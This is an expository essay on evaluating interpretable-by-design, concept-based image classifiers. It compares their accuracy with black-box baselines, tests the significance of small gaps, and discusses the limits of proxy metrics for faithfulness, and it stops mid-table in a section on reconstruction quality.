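# Evaluating an Interpretable-by-Design Classifier: Accuracy, Proxy Metrics, and the Faithfulness and Consistency of Concept Explanations

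## How a concept-based classifier works and what an evaluation must establish

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird or grades of arthritis. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of coefficients. A person can't tell from reading those coefficients why the network gave a particular answer. In an interpretable-by-design classifier, the computation that produces a prediction also provides its explanation. In the concept-based kind, every prediction passes through a layer of concepts. A concept is a property, such as "red eye" or "long beak", that the model represents by one number, called its activation. The explanation lists the concepts and how much each one contributed to the prediction.

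People who build concept-based classifiers claim that the models predict well and that the concepts explain the predictions. Images kept out of training are enough to check the predictions. The explanations are harder to check because nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a network's output, so researchers have invented indirect measures. Judging those measures requires knowing how the models work.

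### Explaining a model afterwards, or building the explanation in

The usual way to explain a classifier is to train a black-box network for accuracy alone and then run a second procedure on it. That procedure may produce a saliency map, which colours the pixels that most affect the output, or fit a simpler model that imitates the network.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that a separate model built to explain a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. An explanation model can also make similar predictions to the original for different reasons. For example, most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, an explanation model can use race to reach much the same predictions,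 and it would then misrepresent how the original works. Rudin also criticized saliency maps, which show where the evidence in an image lies but not how the network uses it. In her example, a photograph of a husky, the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute".

Building the explanation into the classifier avoids having to imitate the classifier afterwards, but constraining the model in this way can reduce its accuracy. A method that starts after training leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, as Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) point out in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, but her evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful columns. For computer vision, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability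 without losing accuracy.

Another reason to build concepts into a classifier is that they may be hard to recover after training. A trained network can be explained in terms of wing colour only if it happens to have formed a usable representation of wing colour. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a bird classifier for accuracy alone and then tried to recover 112 bird attributes from its internal activations with linear probes (linear functions fitted after training). The probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong on average, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for models that had learnt the attributes in training.

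### The form g(x) = Θ(Φ(x))

Concept-based classifiers have two parts and can be written as g(x) = Θ(Φ(x)), where x is the image. The concept extractor Φ turns x into K concept activations, φ₁(x) to φ_K(x). The prediction head Θ turns the activations into one score per class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Φ is normally a deep network and no easier to inspect than any other. Θ is usually a single linear layer with one weight per concept for each class, and the class score is the sum of the activations times their weights. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on synthetic benchmarks, still uses this form. Its models combine a set of detectors, each giving the probability that one concept is present, with a front-end model that maps the concepts to a label.

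*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives three reasons to consider ordinary linear regression readable: its inputs are anchored in observation, for instance as measurements; each coefficient gives the size and direction of one input's contribution; and the contributions add up without mixing. A linear head that takes a network's learnt concepts as inputs instead of measurements keeps the coefficients and the addition but loses the anchoring, which the designer has to find a way to restore.

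### Concepts learnt with labels, and without

Koh and colleagues use annotations to tie each activation in a concept bottleneck model to a concept. People label the training images concept by concept, and training pushes each activation towards its label. One of their two data sets, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for wing colour, beak shape and so on. The other has 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical variables that radiologists use to grade arthritis. The bird model has a linear head, but the x-ray model's Θ is a small three-layer network, so nobody can read a concept's contribution from a single weight.

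Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits Φ to the concept labels and trains Θ on those same labels, even though Θ will later receive Φ's estimates. Sequential training fits Φ in the same way, then trains Θ on Φ's estimates. Joint training fits both parts at once, minimising the classification error plus λ times the concept error. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes a black box. Even at moderate values of λ, the extractor can shift its activations to help predict the class label. This can cause leakage, where an activation carries information beyond what the concept's label conveys.

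Concept labels take a lot of work to collect and can be noisy. The bird attributes were noisy enough that Koh and colleagues set them by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. Later work has reduced the labelling effort. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists methods that convert an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, and notes that concepts can also come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image.

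Without concept labels, the designer has to shape Φ through the training objective. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual requirements: the activations must be sufficient to predict the class, a second network, called a decoder, must be able to reconstruct the image from them, and only a few should be active at once. Activations could meet all three requirements without representing anything a person would recognize.

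Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural networks are an early example. Their class score is a sum of terms θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) is a concept activation and θᵢ(x) is a weight that a second network computes from the image. A penalty keeps the weights nearly constant between similar images, so the model behaves like a linear one near each input. Their formal definition of a self-explaining model requires every hᵢ(x) to be an interpretable representation of x, but the linear form does not ensure this. In practice, they show the user the training images that activate each concept most, and they concede that this part of their work is more subjective than the rest.

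FLINT (Parekh and colleagues, 2020) pairs an unrestricted network f, which makes the prediction, with an interpreter g, which draws its concepts from f's hidden layers and learns to match f's output. The interpreter has the form Θ(Φ(x)). Entropy terms in the objective push each image to activate few concepts and each batch of images to activate many, which discourages concepts that are only the class scores in a different order. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) describes a method known as FLAEM, which similarly attaches a concept encoder, a decoder and a linear concept classifier to an ordinary backbone, the large network that extracts features.

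In both FLINT and FLAEM, the explanation can support a different class from the one the system predicts. Sarkar and colleagues take their headline accuracy from the backbone, not the concept classifier. When they trained without concept labels on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the concept classifier agreed with the backbone on 90.22% of images. For roughly one image in ten, the concepts therefore explain a class that the backbone did not predict. Rudin used the same arithmetic to criticize separate explanation models. Joint training reduces this disagreement but does not eliminate it, so an evaluator of either system has to state whether a number describes the model that makes the prediction or the one that explains it.

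### VisCoIN, FaCT and part-prototype networks

VisCoIN (Parekh et al., 2024) predicts a class from concept activations. A small network learns to compute these activations from the hidden layers of a trained, frozen ResNet50 classifier. The bird data uses 256 activations, each of which starts as a small map of non-negative values. The prediction head pools each map into one number, then applies one linear layer and a softmax. The full predictor, g, is trained to match the frozen classifier's output.

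The new part is how a person finds out what an unlabelled concept stands for. Another network, the concept translator Ω, converts the activations into the input code of a pretrained image generator G, also frozen, so that G(Ω(Φ(x))) reconstructs the original picture. A user can then multiply one activation by three or four, leave the others unchanged and compare the images generated before and after the change. In one published example, the change enlarges the red eye of a bronzed cowbird, and the researchers named the concept "Red-eye" by hand. The classifier does not use the generator to predict the class of the original image.

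In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that the extractor in bottleneck and prototype models remains uninterpretable. Their network consists of B-cos layers, which have no bias terms and scale each output by how well the input aligns with the layer's weights. A stack of these layers is equivalent to multiplying the input by a single matrix, which differs for each input. A sparse autoencoder at an intermediate layer rewrites that layer's features as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are the concepts. There are 8,192 or 16,384 of them, of which at most 32 are active at any position in the image. The layers above receive only the rewritten features, so the prediction is computed from the concepts, and each class score is a sum of concept contributions. The weights in that sum change from image to image, so FaCT has no fixed table of class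 weights.

In part-prototype networks, each concept is a similarity to a patch of a training image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first of these networks, ProtoPNet, and tested it on the same birds. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. The model also holds ten prototypes per species, which are vectors of the same length. For each prototype, it finds the closest grid cell, at distance d, and computes the similarity as log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, so a closer match gives a higher value. A linear layer then weights the similarities. One step of training replaces each prototype with the feature vector of the nearest patch from a training image of its own class, so that each prototype can be displayed as an image. In the worked example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity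 of 3.954 to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

### Relevance, worked on a toy bird classifier

With a linear head one can compute how much each concept contributed to a particular answer. FLINT introduced the formula and VisCoIN uses it almost unchanged. Let ĉ be the predicted class and w(k, ĉ) the weight of concept k for that class. The contribution of concept k is

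αₖ(x) = φₖ(x) · w(k, ĉ)

and its relevance is that contribution divided by the largest absolute contribution of any concept:

rₖ(x) = αₖ(x) / maxⱼ |αⱼ(x)|

Take a classifier with three concepts and two species, A and B, and a photograph with the activations below.

| Concept | Activation | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B | Relevance for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
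| Red eye | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 1 |
| Yellow head | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Long beak | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Class score | | | 1.7 | | 0 | |

The softmax gives A a probability of e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0), about 0.85. The explanation is that the model chose species A mainly because of the red eye, slightly because of the yellow head, and despite the long beak. A concept's relevance to a whole class is its average relevance over all the images that the model assigns to that class.

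Relevance values need not add up to 1, so relevance is only loosely a concept's share of the score, though it is often described that way. Here the values add up to 0.85, and the similarity to the probability of A is a coincidence. They are also relative to the strongest concept in the same image, so if every activation in the table were a tenth as large, the relevances would not change, but the probability of A would fall to about 0.54.

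A less obvious limitation is that the formula uses only the weights of the predicted class. The yellow head has a positive relevance for A because it adds 0.2 to A's score. But it adds 0.5 to B's score, and a softmax depends on the difference between scores, so the yellow head makes A less probable. The relevance correctly describes the yellow head's effect on A's score, but it has the wrong sign if read as the effect on the choice between A and B.

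### Three links, of which a linear head secures one

Now suppose that the "red eye" activation rises with the darkness of the background, because the photographers happened to find species A in dark foliage. Every entry in the table stays the same, with a red-eye activation of 2.0, a weight of 1.0, and a relevance of 1. The arithmetic from concept to prediction is still exact, but the explanation is false because the activation has nothing to do with eyes.

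An evaluation must therefore test three things: whether a concept's activation responds to the property in the image, whether the model uses that activation in its prediction as the explanation shows, and whether a person who sees the explanation understands the concept correctly. A readable linear head establishes only the second, and only if the head itself produces the prediction.

The foliage example is invented, but Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a similar problem in concept bottleneck models trained on the bird data. They used saliency maps to trace single concepts back to images in which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. Those for "leg color" missed the leg under all three saliency methods, in both jointly and independently trained models. This evidence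 is limited because the paper prints only a handful of maps, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to the task. Saliency maps are also explanations produced after training, so they have the weaknesses that Rudin described.

A classifier can have this problem even when its concept accuracy is high. Since Koh and colleagues gave all training birds of a species the same attributes, an extractor could score well on "black wing" by recognising a crow from its outline. They caution that a skewed validation set can make a model that has learnt spurious correlations look accurate on its concepts. FaCT goes further on this link than the other designs, because its B-cos layers let one trace an activation back to the pixels that produced it. But the trace does not show whether the colour, shape or texture of those pixels mattered.

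Concepts are hardest for people to understand when they have no labels. When Parekh and colleagues raised the activation of one VisCoIN face concept, the generated person squinted more and also had a stronger beard, so neither "squinting" nor "beard" would be the right name on its own. Part-prototype networks have a similar problem, because image parts that they score as similar may not look alike to a person. *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), reproduces an example from ProtoTree, a prototype network arranged as a decision tree, in which pairs of such parts have similarities between 0.960 and 0.993. One remedy in the survey is to show several patches for each prototype instead of one. This makes the common pattern easier to see, but the viewer still has to work out what the pattern is.

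## Predictive accuracy as the first measurement

The easiest claim to check is that the classifier predicts well. An evaluator runs it on labelled images kept out of training and measures the share it classifies correctly. Parekh and colleagues put accuracy first among their metrics for VisCoIN, ahead of any concept metrics.

An interpretable-by-design classifier uses the same network to make predictions and explain them, so any accuracy it loses is a result of the design.

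An exact explanation is also of little use if the classifier is inaccurate. If a model names the wrong species in half of all photographs, an engineer may want to know why it makes those mistakes, but a birdwatcher learns nothing about the bird from the explanations.

The other reason to measure accuracy first is that interpretability scores are easy to raise if accuracy is allowed to fall. A bird classifier could have a single concept, always active at the same strength, and a prediction head that always picks the same species. Its explanation would be exact, short and identical for every image, but with 200 species in roughly equal numbers, it would be right about 0.5% of the time. Ordinary tuning can move a model some way in that direction. VisCoIN's training objective includes a penalty that pushes concept activations towards zero, so that fewer concepts are active at once. When Parekh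 and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 2, accuracy on the bird data barely changed, from 79.44% to 79.54%. At a weight of 20 it fell to 76%, yet an evaluator who looked only at how few concepts were active would tend to prefer that model.

### VisCoIN against its black-box baseline

Measuring any accuracy lost by making a classifier interpretable requires a black-box baseline, a classifier with the same backbone trained only for accuracy. For VisCoIN, this is the ResNet50 network whose hidden layers VisCoIN uses as input. Parekh and colleagues compared the two on CUB (birds), Stanford Cars (196 car models) and CelebA-HQ (portraits labelled young or old). They also trained FLINT and FLAEM with the same number of concepts as VisCoIN. The table gives the percentage of test images that each system classified correctly.

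| Data set | Black box | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 80.56 | 79.44 | 77.2 | 51.76 |
| Stanford Cars | 82.28 | 79.89 | 75.95 | 50.02 |
| CelebA-HQ | 87.71 | 87.71 | 87.25 | 88.18 |

VisCoIN loses 1.12 points of accuracy on birds, 2.39 on cars and nothing on faces. The systems score almost the same on faces, perhaps because that task has only two classes, and guessing would already get about half of a balanced test set right.

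The low FLAEM figures show that its concept classifier predicts bird species poorly in this set-up, but they don't show that FLAEM would get half the birds wrong if used as its designers intended. The table gives the accuracy of the concept classifier, whereas Sarkar and colleagues took their headline accuracy from the backbone. The backbones also differ. Parekh and colleagues rebuilt FLINT on the same frozen ResNet50, but FLAEM's design was harder to fit to that network, so they mostly kept its default settings and its own backbone, which resembles the larger ResNet101.

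The choice of backbone can affect accuracy more than the concepts. In another experiment on the bird data, Parekh and colleagues replaced ResNet50 with ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The new black box reached 86.66% accuracy, and the VisCoIN built on it reached 85.86%. This VisCoIN is 5.3 points more accurate than the ResNet50 black box but 0.8 points less accurate than its own baseline. Comparing it with the ResNet50 black box would make interpretability appear to improve accuracy, when the whole gain came from the better backbone.

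### How certain is a gap of 1.12 points?

The standard CUB test set has 5,794 photographs, so 1.12 points is about 65 of them. A different sample of photographs would have given a somewhat different gap. For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, each tested on its own independent sample of n images, the standard error of the difference is

√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

For accuracies of 0.8056 and 0.7944 on 5,794 test images, the standard error of the difference is 0.0074, or 0.74 points. The gap of 1.12 points is about 1.5 standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 2.6 points. On this calculation, the data are compatible with no loss in accuracy. The same calculation for Stanford Cars, whose standard test set has 8,041 images, puts the gap of 2.39 points at nearly four standard errors, so that loss is hard to attribute to chance.

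But the samples were not independent, because both models classified the same photographs. Some photographs are hard for any model because the bird is half hidden or badly lit, and both models will tend to misclassify them. This shared difficulty adds noise to each model's accuracy but cancels in the difference between the two, which the formula above does not account for.

A paired test does. Let b be the number of images that only the black box gets right, and c the number that only VisCoIN gets right. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which model is better. If the two were equally good, each of the b + c remaining images would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss, and the difference b − c would have a standard deviation of √(b + c). McNemar's test therefore uses

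z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The numerator is 65 in any case. The denominator depends on how often exactly one of the models is right:

- If their errors were unrelated, that would happen on about 1,850 images, and z would be 1.5, as before.
- If it happened on 10% of the test set, or 579 images, z would be 2.7, which is strong evidence of a real loss.

The z statistic reaches the usual 5% threshold of 1.96 when b + c is about 1,100 images, or 19% of the test set. VisCoIN reads the black box's hidden layers and learns to reproduce its output, so the two models probably share many mistakes, and the z of 1.5 is probably too low. The published accuracies determine b − c but not b + c, so they can't show whether z passes the threshold. Anyone with both models' predictions can count b and c in a few lines of code, and papers that report small accuracy gaps should include these counts.

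Both calculations treat the two networks as fixed, so neither covers the variation that comes from training. Training VisCoIN again from a different random start would give a slightly different network. When Parekh and colleagues made a small design change, removing a penalty that discourages concepts from relying on the same features, bird accuracy fell from 79.44% to 79.25%. A different random start could plausibly change it as much. The mean and spread of several runs would show whether the ranking of two close systems is reliable.

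Tuning on the test images also introduces error, since a model chosen for its test results will look slightly better than it is. Parekh and colleagues justify their choice of one loss weight with results on the bird test set. They chose it for the quality of the reconstructed images, so the effect on the accuracy figure is probably small. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues shortlisted versions of FaCT using 50 held-out training images per class, which is safer.

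### FaCT on ImageNet

A method that works on birds and cars may fail on a broader collection of images. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT on ImageNet with two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, inserting the concept layer at different depths. The largest loss of accuracy was under 3 points. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the standard error of a difference is at most 0.32 points, even if we treat the samples as independent, so a loss of one point would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

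The baselines here are B-cos networks without a concept layer, so the comparison measures only the accuracy lost by adding that layer. But a B-cos network is itself a constrained design, so a hospital choosing between FaCT and an ordinary network would also have to count any accuracy lost by using a B-cos network instead of an ordinary one.

On the bird data, FaCT lost less than 1 point of accuracy when the concept layer was placed at either of the two later blocks of a B-cos ResNet-34. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also report that published accuracies for a standard ResNet-34, ProtoPNet and one of ProtoPNet's successors are all below 77%, but warn that the training recipes may differ. With that caveat, the figures suggest that FaCT is competitive on birds, but they don't measure how much accuracy a model loses by using prototypes.

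### Accuracy is different from agreement with the black box

VisCoIN learns from the black box's outputs rather than the true labels, so one might measure both how often it names the right species (accuracy) and how often it agrees with the black box, which papers sometimes call fidelity. If both models mistake a crow for a raven, the shared error counts toward fidelity but not accuracy.

VisCoIN and the black box could have similar accuracies and still disagree on many images. Their accuracies of 80.56% and 79.44% add up to 160%, so both must be right on at least 60% of the images. They could give different answers on all of the other 40%, or on only the 1.12% that separates their accuracies. Agreement could therefore lie anywhere between 60% and 98.88%, and finding the actual figure requires counting the images on which their predictions match.

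Whether accuracy or agreement with the black box matters more depends on which network makes the decision. VisCoIN replaces the black box, so its users need accuracy against the true labels, and a disagreement does no harm when VisCoIN is right. Agreement matters more in FLINT, where the interpreter only explains another network's prediction. FLINT's 77.2% on birds is the interpreter's accuracy, which doesn't measure how many of the black box's predictions the interpreter can explain.

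Learning from the black box need not hurt accuracy against the true labels. When Parekh and colleagues trained VisCoIN on the true bird labels instead, accuracy fell to 78.89%. That is 32 fewer images classified correctly, a difference well within chance on the independent calculation. The black box's outputs are also practical because they exist for any image, including the synthetic images from the generator, which make up half of each VisCoIN training batch and have no true labels.

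### Accuracy depends on how many concepts the model may use

VisCoIN reaches 79.44% accuracy on birds by summing over 256 concepts, more than anyone would read in an explanation. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that a linear head is tedious to interpret when the list of concepts is long, and they measured accuracy when the head receives only the N most strongly activated concepts for each image, with the rest set to zero. CelebA-HQ has only 64 concepts, so its column ends at 64.

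| Concepts kept (N) | CUB-200 | Stanford Cars | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.75 | 13.38 | 79.92 |
| 8 | 42.25 | 26.43 | 80.63 |
| 16 | 59.28 | 45.75 | 84.00 |
| 32 | 70.07 | 62.76 | 86.90 |
| 64 | 76.25 | 72.43 | 87.71 |
| 128 | 78.97 | 77.20 | – |
| 256 | 79.44 | 79.89 | – |

Parekh and colleagues conclude that keeping about a quarter of the concepts generally preserves good accuracy. That is fair for birds, where accuracy falls by 3.2 points with 64 concepts, but for cars it falls by 7.5 points, three times the original gap to the black box. Sixty-four concepts is also still a long list. With eight, about as many as a person might be willing to read, the bird classifier is wrong more than half the time.

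The table probably understates how accurate the model can be with short explanations. The filter keeps the concepts with the highest activations, which may not be the ones that contribute most, because a strongly active concept can have a weight near zero for the class in question. The model also appears not to have been retrained for each N, so it could not adapt to the shorter list. In a separate experiment, Parekh and colleagues trained VisCoIN with only 64 concepts from the start, and it reached 78.91%, against 76.25% for the best 64 out of 256, which suggests how much this adaptation matters. However, the smaller dictionary made the reconstructed images worse.

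The number of concepts in use also complicates the comparison between systems. VisCoIN beats FLINT by 2.2 points on birds. Both have 256 concepts available, but an average of 27.1 concepts per class have a relevance above 0.2 in VisCoIN, compared with 10.2 in FLINT. Parekh and colleagues attribute this difference to FLINT's entropy terms, which compress the concept layer. FLINT is therefore less accurate but gives shorter explanations, and the accuracy table shows only the difference in accuracy. To compare the two properly, one would plot accuracy against the number of concepts for each system and see whether one curve lies above the other.

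Parchami-Araghi and colleagues draw such a plot for FaCT on ImageNet. Accuracy rises with the number of concepts active per image, and a concept layer placed earlier in the network needs more active concepts to reach the same accuracy. At an early transformer block, the researchers had to double the number of concepts allowed at each image position, from 32 to 64, because accuracy was poor at lower limits. A reader can see most of the evidence for a class without looking at every active concept, since far fewer cover 80% of the positive contribution to a single class score, though the prediction also uses the rest.

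### Must interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin considers the trade-off a myth, partly because many data sets allow a large set of different models that predict about equally well, and she argues that a set that large probably contains an interpretable one. She also argues that people who can read a model can find and correct faults in their data, which may raise accuracy over the course of a project. The comparisons above cannot measure that second benefit because they hold the data fixed.

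Most people who build concept-based image classifiers expect interpretability to reduce accuracy. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues expect accuracy to rise with the number of active concepts, and Parekh and colleagues describe shorter explanations as reducing accuracy. Rudin's argument doesn't really contradict them. It gives reason to think that a good interpretable model is likely to exist, but training still has to find it, and an objective that includes sparse activations and faithful reconstruction of the image is harder to satisfy than one that includes only correct classification.

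Work from 2025 reports small losses in accuracy. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* introduces a classifier that treats each unlabelled concept as a random variable that is either on or off. According to its abstract, the model needs fewer concepts than earlier ones, generalizes better than existing unsupervised concept-based models, and nearly matches black-box performance. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025) addresses the length of explanations directly. It discovers concepts in the features of a pretrained black box, selects a subset for each image, and passes only those to a sparse linear classifier. Easy images can then have short explanations without holding hard ones to the same limit.

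These results only partly support Rudin. VisCoIN and the selective model both inherit their features from a network already trained for accuracy alone. When such a model comes within a point or two of the black box, the result shows that the last step, from features to class, can pass through concepts with little loss of accuracy, but not whether a network that people could read from the pixels upwards would do as well. FaCT is better evidence on that question because its B-cos layers also constrain the extractor, although a trace back to pixels still falls short of a readable computation.

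Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "interpretable". If a linear layer over 256 concepts is enough, accuracy on the bird data falls by about one point, which may be hard to tell from chance. If the explanation has to fit into eight concepts, the same model loses 38 points, though retraining would probably recover some of them. For images, a general claim about how much interpretability reduces accuracy means little unless it specifies the number of concepts.

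### Accurate predictions from random concepts

*VLG-CBM* (2024), a paper on concept bottleneck models trained with help from vision-language models, found that even randomly chosen concepts can support high accuracy if the prediction head can use enough of them. This is a worse problem with large concept sets than the tedium of reading them.

Linear algebra explains why. Suppose the backbone turns an image into d features, collected in a vector h, and that a black-box classifier computes its class scores as Vh, where V is a matrix of weights. Now define K "concepts" as random weighted sums of the features, Rh, where R is a K × d matrix of random numbers. If K is at least d, then R almost certainly has a left inverse, a matrix R⁺ for which R⁺R is the identity. A head with the weights VR⁺ then gives

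(VR⁺)(Rh) = Vh

These are exactly the black box's scores, because the linear head undid the random concepts' scrambling of the features. One could name the first concept "red eye" and the second "long beak" without changing the accuracy. With fewer than d concepts, the head can no longer recover the features fully, but it may recover enough to predict well.

The unscrambling needs many weights per class, and *VLG-CBM* uses this to control for it. The number of effective concepts is the average number of non-zero weights that each class has in the linear head:

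NEC = (1/C) · Σ_c Σ_k 1[w(k, c) ≠ 0]

Here C is the number of classes, and the bracket counts 1 for each non-zero weight. The toy classifier with three concepts and two species has six non-zero weights, so its NEC is 3. When models are compared at the same small NEC, such as 5, each head has to recognise a species from about five concepts. Five well-chosen properties of a bird might be enough for that, but five random sums of features rarely are. Fixing the NEC differs from using VisCoIN's top-N filter, which limits the active concepts in each image but lets a class have non-zero weights for all 256.

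Accuracy is much more informative at a fixed NEC, but it still doesn't test what the concepts mean. A designer could use the black box's 200 class scores for birds as the concepts, giving each species a weight of 1 on its own score and 0 on all the others. The NEC would be 1, the lowest value at which every class has any evidence, and the accuracy would be the black box's full 80.56%. If the designer labelled the bronzed cowbird score "red eye", the model's explanation for every bronzed cowbird it recognised would be "red eye", even when the eye was hidden in the photograph.

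## Metrics that need no human subjects: what they can and cannot show

Accuracy doesn't measure whether people understand a model's explanations. Researchers can test this by showing the explanations to people, but such experiments take time and money and often need ethical approval, and a research group may train dozens of versions of a model before settling on one. Nobody can calculate interpretability directly, so researchers often avoid these experiments by using proxies that a computer can calculate from the model and a set of images, such as the number of concepts in an explanation.

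### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the usual way of sorting evaluations, which has three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real job with the system. For a diagnostic classifier, doctors would diagnose patients, and the researcher would measure whether the explanations helped them, for example to catch more errors. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. A participant might see a photograph and an explanation and try to predict the model's answer, correct or not. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher picks a formal definition of interpretability, such as the number of features a model uses, and shows that a new model does better on it than its rivals.

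Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the class of models or the regulariser (a penalty in the training objective, such as VisCoIN's penalty on active concepts). For example, if earlier studies showed that people can follow short decision trees, an engineer can reasonably report that a new algorithm produces shorter trees, or more accurate ones of the same length. They say it may also suit methods that are not yet mature, and cases where human experiments would be unethical. It might be unethical, for instance, to test an unproven explanation on doctors who are treating real patients.

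Parekh and colleagues describe their metrics for VisCoIN as functionally grounded and cite this taxonomy. Their way of showing concepts was new, so earlier studies could hardly have validated it. The better justification for using these metrics is that the method was still immature, so the metrics serve as a first screening.

Validation with human subjects came late even for older designs. Five years after ProtoPNet, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) wrote in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that researchers had not sufficiently explored how interpretable such networks are to their users, and they tested this with experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

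### Which proxy fits which task?

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which proxies predict success in which applications. To find out, they proposed a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method's help, such as how well doctors using a decision tree of depth less than four identified pneumonia patients under 30.

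Matrix factorisation could then look for a few hidden factors behind the results, much as a film recommendation system does with viewers' ratings. It gives each task t and each method m a short list of numbers, u and v, such that the performance in each cell is roughly

M(t, m) ≈ u₁(t)·v₁(m) + u₂(t)·v₂(m) + …

If the first factor turns out to be brevity, a decision at a patient's bedside would have a large u₁, because the doctor has little time to read. A search for patterns in a large data set would have a small u₁, because the scientist may have hours. The number of concepts in an explanation would then be a good proxy for usefulness at the bedside but a poor one in the laboratory. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several such factors, including the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user wants the reason for one decision or a general pattern. They also expect some experts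 to prefer a larger model that confirms what those experts already know to a smaller, more opaque one, in which case shorter explanations are not always better.

Filling the matrix would take a lot of work, because each cell requires an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore suggested testing the hypothesised factors on simulated tasks first. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) proposed a more direct approach, asking users in a given field what kind of explanation they need and then designing a method to provide it. Neither approach has produced a settled guide. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, January 2026), a review of metrics that need no human subjects, still described guidelines for selecting metrics as an open research topic.

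### What a proxy can establish

A proxy metric can rank models on a stated property, such as explanation length, without an experiment. A classifier that uses five concepts per class has shorter explanations than one that uses fifty.

A proxy can also refute a claim. Suppose a designer says a model relies on its "red eye" concept, but setting that activation to zero leaves every class score unchanged. The claim is false, however convincing the concept looks. If the scores did change, the test would not refute the claim, but the activation might still respond to dark foliage.

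Automatic metrics can also help catch a model getting worse. An engineer who retrains a classifier every month can recompute the same metrics each time and investigate any sudden change. Parekh and colleagues also used metrics during design. In their ablation studies (experiments that remove or change one component at a time), they trained fifteen variants of the bird model and measured the reconstructed images for each. Few groups could run fifteen user studies. Automatic metrics are also practical for large sets of concepts. A person who spent one minute on each of the 16,384 concepts in the larger FaCT dictionary would need 273 hours.

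A stronger reason than cost to leave people out of faithfulness evaluations is that they may prefer a plausible explanation to a correct one. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects warnings from the literature that a plausible explanation may be incorrect. For the classifier that had learnt to recognise species A by its dark background, a birdwatcher would probably reject the correct explanation, "dark background", and accept the false one, "red eye". People who judge an explanation by how it looks can't tell whether a strange one comes from a bad model or is a bad explanation of a good model. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a reasonable-looking explanation is also ambiguous, because it may be an unfaithful account of a flawed model.

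A proxy metric alone can't show that people understand an explanation. Swapping the names of two concepts makes every explanation that mentions either one wrong, but it doesn't change accuracy or any other metric calculated only from the images, activations and weights. Metrics that compare activations with human labels would detect the swap, but they work only for properties that somebody has labelled.

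Proxy metrics also cannot show that an explanation helps anyone. A doctor might understand every concept and still make the same diagnoses, or might trust a wrong prediction because it came with an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore ask that the evaluation match the claim. Counting concepts is enough to support a claim that a model is sparser, but a claim that it helps doctors requires testing the model with doctors, or at least running a human experiment on a closely related task.

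### Reconstruction quality as a proxy

VisCoIN and FLINT both have a decoder. If its reconstruction resembles the original photograph, the activations have presumably kept much of what was in it. Parekh and colleagues also need good reconstructions because VisCoIN explains its concepts through generated images. They report three measures, all of which are better when lower:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels.
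- LPIPS passes both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between the resulting features, which tracks perceived similarity better than pixel differences do.
- FID compares the average and spread of network features over the whole set of reconstructions with those over the whole set of originals.

| Measure on CUB-200 | FLINT | VisCoIN |
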